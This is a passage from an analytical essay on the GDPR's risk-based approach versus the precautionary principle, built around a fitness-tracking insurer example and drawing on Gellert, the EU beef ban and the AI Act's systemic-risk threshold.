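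On this reading, the insurer would first ask how likely it is to break the rules, for example by collecting more fitness data than it needs. It would then consider how a breach could harm customers, for example through discrimination against those with disabilities. It could not trade the principles for €2 million, because they apply at every level of risk. Gellert concluded that compliance risk reconciles the rights-based approach with the controller's new task of managing risks.

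In *What could possibly go wrong?* (January 2025), Dariusz Kloza, Thibaut D'hulst and Malik Aouadi relay the objection that Gellert's reading contradicts both the wording of the GDPR and the role that risk plays in it. They point out that the GDPR is concerned with risks to individuals, whereas fines, compensation claims and reputational damage are risks to the controller and belong to a separate process. The disagreement is partly about terms, since they use "compliance risk" for the company's losses, while Gellert measured severity by the effect on people's rights. But Gellert's reading leaves out harm from lawful processing. If the insurer follows every rule and some customers still injure themselves chasing a step target, there is no compliance failure unless a court stretches the principle of fairness to cover the harm.

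"Compliance risk" is also an unfortunate term for a critic who started from Power. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership lists it alongside credit risk and fraud risk among fourteen types of risk that companies routinely assess, and a manager who sees it there will probably think of fines. So a concept meant to protect customers' rights could easily revert to protecting the company.

In a 2020 book, Gellert returned to the practical problems and classed the risk-based approach as "meta-regulation", in which authorities make organisations regulate themselves and then judge how well they do it. The organisations help to set the standards, monitor themselves and correct their own behaviour, and in doing so recast their activities as risk management. Gellert found problems with the techniques for assessing risks, the cooperation between authorities and organisations, and what organisations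 do in practice.

The later work therefore revises the 2015 critique without withdrawing it. Gellert came to think that controllers can manage risks while the data protection principles stay in force, which answers the fear that risk analysis would replace them. The doubts about leaving the assessment to controllers remain, and the text of the GDPR does less to answer them because they concern how people apply it.

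Recent evidence suggests that applying it is still difficult. Kloza and his colleagues found that risk assessments are often imprecise, leave risks out or confuse basic concepts. More than ten years after the Centre for Information Policy Leadership had called for a comprehensive list of possible harms, few people had tried to make one. *What could possibly go wrong?* proposes a database of negative consequences, with labels for features such as the vulnerability of the people affected. An assessor could filter it for the case at hand, which might remind them to consider the woman in hiding.

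The GDPR suggests that the assessment should be objective. Kloza and his colleagues think full objectivity is unattainable because knowledge is scarce, people differ in their attitudes to risk, and assessors tend to conclude that they have done enough. They infer that controllers must make reasonable efforts to identify risks but are not liable merely for missing one. That seems fair, since nobody can foresee everything. But controllers must also document their efforts for authorities that may review them with hindsight. This gives the insurer a reason to write its assessment for a future inspector instead of for its customers.

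## Precaution as an alternative

The insurer's analysts did not know the probability but had to choose a number for it, and that number determined the decision. An authority that follows the precautionary principle can act without such a number while the science is still unsettled.

Prevention deals with known risks. A ban on asbestos is prevention because asbestos is known to cause cancer. A ban on a new insulating fibre would be precaution if laboratory animals had developed tumours after inhaling it but nobody had yet studied the builders who install it. *The precautionary principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004), which sets out a model of precautionary regulation for the EU, reserves the term "prevention" for threats that are both serious and certain, and uses "precaution" where there are well-founded hypotheses about harm but no final evidence of it.

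The idea of precaution came from German environmental policy, which called it *Vorsorge* (foresight), and from Swedish pollution law. Vargas and De Gregorio trace its spread through international conferences on the North Sea to the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the Declaration, governments facing serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures. The Maastricht Treaty of the same year made precaution a principle of European environmental policy.

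### The beef ban and the conditions of 2000

In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, was the most likely cause of a new fatal disease in people. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef. The United Kingdom and British farmers both challenged the ban, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in two judgments on 5 May 1998. The court held that the EU's institutions may take protective measures when it is uncertain whether a risk to health exists or how large it is, without waiting for the danger to become fully apparent.

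*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, cites both judgments and gives a fuller version of the test. Studies must be insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, real harm to public health must remain likely if the risk materialises, and the restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory. The Commission had described the beef ban as temporary, but the EU did not fully lift it until 2006.

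The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out when authorities may rely on the principle. They must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. The evaluation covers what the hazard is, how severe its effects are, who comes into contact with it, and how large the resulting risk is. The principle applies only if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves the risk uncertain.

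Any precautionary measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the EU has chosen, non-discriminatory, and consistent with earlier measures in similar cases. The authority must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measure when new data appear. It may also require a producer to supply the missing evidence. In its press release, the European Commission said these guidelines would stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

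A precautionary measure can be as drastic as withdrawing a product from the market, an example given in EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's summary of the communication. But an authority may also fund research, warn the public, or decide after examining the matter to do nothing.

### How Gellert came to precaution

Wright, Gellert and colleagues connected precaution with privacy in *Precaution and privacy impact assessments as modes towards risk management* (2011), four years before Gellert's article. They called precaution the best theoretical framework for acting on uncertain risks, and treated the privacy impact assessment (PIA), a forerunner of the DPIA, as a tool for putting it into practice. Their chapter appeared in a European Commission collection, von Schomberg's *Towards Responsible Research and Innovation in the Information and Communication Technologies*.

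Wright and colleagues argued, partly following Beck, that innovation now moves too fast for anyone to master its consequences, so people who wait for complete knowledge will act too late. They thought it logical to extend precaution to privacy, since lawmakers had already extended it from health and the environment to consumer protection. They supported this step mainly with a Swiss study of pervasive computing (small computers built into everyday objects), and said little about what would replace laboratory evidence when the possible harm is to privacy.

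Wright and colleagues make a stronger case for public participation. Citizens live with the results of officials' decisions, and may have voted before anyone had heard of the technology. Knowledge is also incomplete, so a minority may have noticed something the majority missed. The chapter's model was the British data protection authority's privacy impact assessment handbook. An organisation circulates a paper on its project, sets up a consultative group, analyses the risks with it, writes a report, and finally checks whether it has carried out the promised safeguards. Wright and colleagues conceded that companies do not have to be as democratic as governments, and that whoever runs the project still takes the final decision.

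However, they also recommended PIAs as a way for organisations to protect their reputation and limit their liability, and wanted PIAs to become part of general risk management. This is close to what worried Power. So in 2011 Gellert's work still combined precaution with risk management, and he treated them as alternatives only later.

Gellert's 2012 conference paper, *Can privacy impact assessment mitigate civil liability?*, looked at compensation. A good PIA could show that an organisation was not at fault, or it could support the "development risk defence", by which a producer escapes liability for a danger that was undiscoverable with the scientific knowledge of the time. Such a rule would reward organisations for assessing risks beforehand by reducing what they owe the people they harm. If nobody could have known that the insurer's watches misread a rare heart condition, a customer with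 that condition would bear the €200 loss herself.

In *Data protection*, Gellert raised precaution only tentatively, and on the condition that data protection does regulate risks. Researchportal.be lists another text on precaution from the same year, by Gellert, Eugenio Mantovani and Paul De Hert, about a "precautionary tool chest" for regulating nanomaterials. Judging by the earlier 2011 chapter, a precautionary form of data protection would probably involve early action, measures that authorities can revise, and a say for people outside the organisation.

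### The insurer under precaution

The insurer that wants to track the fitness of 100,000 customers can serve as an example. The procedure below is invented, but it uses the Commission's conditions.

The authority must first show reasonable grounds for concern, such as medical studies in which watches misread certain heart rhythms, together with the insurer's plan to base premiums on the readings. A general dislike of tracking would not be enough. The insurer must then produce the evidence. Renn and colleagues place the burden of persuasion on those who propose an activity when its risks are scientifically uncertain, and Wright and colleagues counted it as a benefit of PIAs that they make promoters prove a technology harmless. Nobody can prove complete harmlessness, so it would be fair to require the insurer to show that the chance of a wrongful loss is well below 10%, the point at which the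 scheme's expected harm equals its benefit.

Until then, the authority could limit the scheme to 2,000 volunteers for one year. The insurer would calculate premiums from their watch data but not charge them, so no volunteer would lose €200. Independent doctors would check every increase the insurer would have made. If the true chance is 1%, they should find about 20 wrongful increases, and if it is 10%, about 200. The typical sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the authority could easily tell the two cases apart.

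Waiting can also mean losing benefits, however. If the €2 million benefit accrues over a year, it comes to €20 per customer. At a 1% chance of loss, the expected harm is €2 per customer, so keeping the other 98,000 people out of the scheme for a year gives up a net benefit of 98,000 × €18, or about €1.76 million. At a 20% chance, the expected harm is €40, and the same delay avoids a net loss of €1.96 million. The authority does not know which probability is right, but it can lift the limit next year, whereas a customer who has lost her cover because of a faulty reading may not easily get it back.

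The authority would consult customers, patients' organisations and heart specialists, including specialists who disagree with the majority. It should also hear from people who do not want a watch, since they may pay more than those who wear one. It would review the limit after twelve months, or sooner if the errors clustered in one illness. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because volunteers are probably fitter than other customers and a one-year trial cannot show what will happen to the data in ten years.

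National authorities could already impose some of this, because the GDPR lets them limit processing temporarily. But under the GDPR this is a power to correct unlawful processing, and uncertainty about harm is not listed as a sufficient reason to use it.

### Dangers on both sides

Critics of the precautionary principle have long worried about its effect on innovation and legal certainty. Vargas and De Gregorio cite one of them, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Laws of Fear*. Sunstein argues that a strong version of the principle, which requires regulation wherever harm is possible, rules out every option, including doing nothing. For example, a country that closes its nuclear power stations as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. He thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only because people focus on one vivid danger and overlook the dangers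 the remedy creates.

The insurer's watches could also detect an irregular heartbeat before the wearer notices anything. A year's delay might leave one of the excluded customers undiagnosed, and perhaps lead to a stroke that treatment would have prevented. The authority has to include her in its calculation, although nobody will ever be able to identify her.

The conditions of 2000 meet much of this objection, because they require authorities to consider the consequences of both acting and not acting. Sunstein largely accepts weak versions of the principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. But the more carefully an authority compares the dangers of acting and of not acting, the more precaution resembles the risk management it was supposed to replace. It still differs in who must produce the evidence, what the company may do in the meantime, and who else has a say. These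 procedural differences matter a good deal to customers whose insurer would otherwise choose its own figures.

Criticism of such figures has continued since the 2015 article. VUB, Gellert's former university, is running a research project with the University of Białystok until 2027. The project is based on the view that data protection assessments can create an "illusion of scientific evidence". Experts usually carry them out in private, with tools unsuited to uncertainty and ignorance. The project shares much of Gellert's diagnosis, but it proposes a concept of "subjective risk to a right" as the remedy.

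### Uncertain facts and disputed values

Suppose the trial shows that the chance of a wrongful loss is exactly 1%. Some people would still object to a health insurer that monitors its customers in their sleep, or that charges unfit people more. They do not dispute the facts, so further data will not persuade them. A measure meant to last until the science is clearer would then have no natural end.

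Renn and colleagues call this kind of disagreement ambiguity and distinguish it from scientific uncertainty. In their model, regulators first screen a threat and then choose a procedure to suit it. An uncertain threat goes to a precautionary appraisal, in which experts and interested groups compare the available options without relying on probabilities. An ambiguous threat, which may be a simple and well-understood risk, calls for a wider public discussion, for example in a citizens' jury. If a threat has several of these features, regulators can treat each one separately. In the insurer's case, the accuracy of the watches would go to a precautionary appraisal, and the fairness of fitness-based premiums to a public discussion. Precaution can therefore deal with only part of the case, and possibly the easier part.

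von Grafenstein (2021), in *Refining the Concept of the Right to Data Protection in Article 8*, offers a partial answer. Data protection law has no laboratory, but it does have a list of fundamental rights, which von Grafenstein uses as an objective scale for deciding which risks count. If a controller merely intends to evaluate people, treat them in a certain way or influence them, this is a "reasonable ground" for precautionary protection, even if nobody can yet point to a specific danger to another right. The insurer's plan to score its customers' fitness would thus bring it under the law from the start, whatever the probability of a €200 loss.

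Von Grafenstein finds purpose limitation especially suitable where knowledge is uncertain. The insurer must say in advance how it wants to use the heartbeat readings, which gives customers and authorities an early sign of where harm could arise. If it later wants to sell the readings to employers, it must consider whether this adds a new risk, such as hurting a customer's chances of finding work. This is a good defence of a principle that critics often dismiss as out of date.

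But the defence makes only part of data protection precautionary. Von Grafenstein and Wunderlich (2019), in *The concept of data protection law*, had already distinguished precautionary from preventive strategies, and in 2021 von Grafenstein described a range from harm-based rules through the risk-based approach to precaution. On this view, protection should increase as controllers gain more power over people through information and as the risks become more specific. Unspecific risks alone do not usually outweigh a controller's legitimate interest in processing. For von Grafenstein, then, precaution helps explain why the law applies so early, but seldom justifies stopping a company from processing data. The insurer's intention is also a known fact, so "precaution" here means early protection more than action under scientific uncertainty.

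Precaution doesn't avoid the weighing that troubled van der Sloot either, since the Commission's conditions include proportionality and a comparison of costs and benefits. Wright and colleagues had tried to improve the weighing by distinguishing two kinds. In "weak balancing", one value can gain only what another loses. In "strong balancing", decision-makers first ask how much erosion of a right a democratic state can accept, and whether another measure would serve both values. For example, the insurer could have the watch itself check whether its wearer has met a weekly exercise goal and report only yes or no. It might then keep most of its savings without seeing any heart data. This is a sensible way to look for solutions, but where no such alternative exists, somebody still has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much money.

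### Precaution in EU digital law

EU lawmakers have not openly taken up Gellert's suggestion. Vargas and De Gregorio find that neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, formally invokes the precautionary principle. They compare these laws with the rules for medicines, under which companies run trials but public agencies decide whether a drug may go on sale. Digital companies mostly assess their own risks, and authorities typically step in after something has gone wrong. The remedy is then usually an adjustment, such as closer monitoring for bias, rather than a ban.

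Vargas and De Gregorio attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of measuring digital harms and partly to private companies' control of the data and expertise that an authority would need. The EU therefore judges digital risks by constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. This allows the law to adapt to new technology, but they warn that people's rights may suffer considerably before anyone enforces the rules.

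They see elements of precaution in the prohibited practices of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and in its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a large scale. They correctly place the prohibitions in Article 5, but they cite Article 28b(2) and Annex VIII for the threshold. In the final Act, the threshold is in Article 51 and the accompanying criteria are in Annex XIII.

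The threshold is a better example of precaution than the ban on certain kinds of social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or character. Legislators banned these practices mainly because they thought them wrong, and were not waiting for evidence. They set the threshold under uncertainty, since nobody knows at what size a general-purpose model becomes dangerous. The Act presumes a systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the developer and the rule can be reviewed, much as the Commission envisaged in 2000. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* goes further, arguing that the precautionary principle could help states justify restrictions on AI products that might cause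 irreversible damage.

The AI Act also differs from the GDPR in who assesses the risk. Dunn and De Gregorio, writing about the proposed Act, contrast the GDPR's bottom-up approach with a top-down one in which the legislature classifies more of the risks itself. This addresses one of the main objections to the risk-based approach without relying on precaution, since a company cannot use its own risk estimate to avoid a category fixed by law. However, fixed categories fit individual cases less well. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important provisions of the Act do not really follow it, although the Act contains the tools to correct this.

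The legislature has already classified the insurer's case as high-risk. Under the AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if they assess individuals' risks or set their premiums in life and health insurance, and an insurer must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
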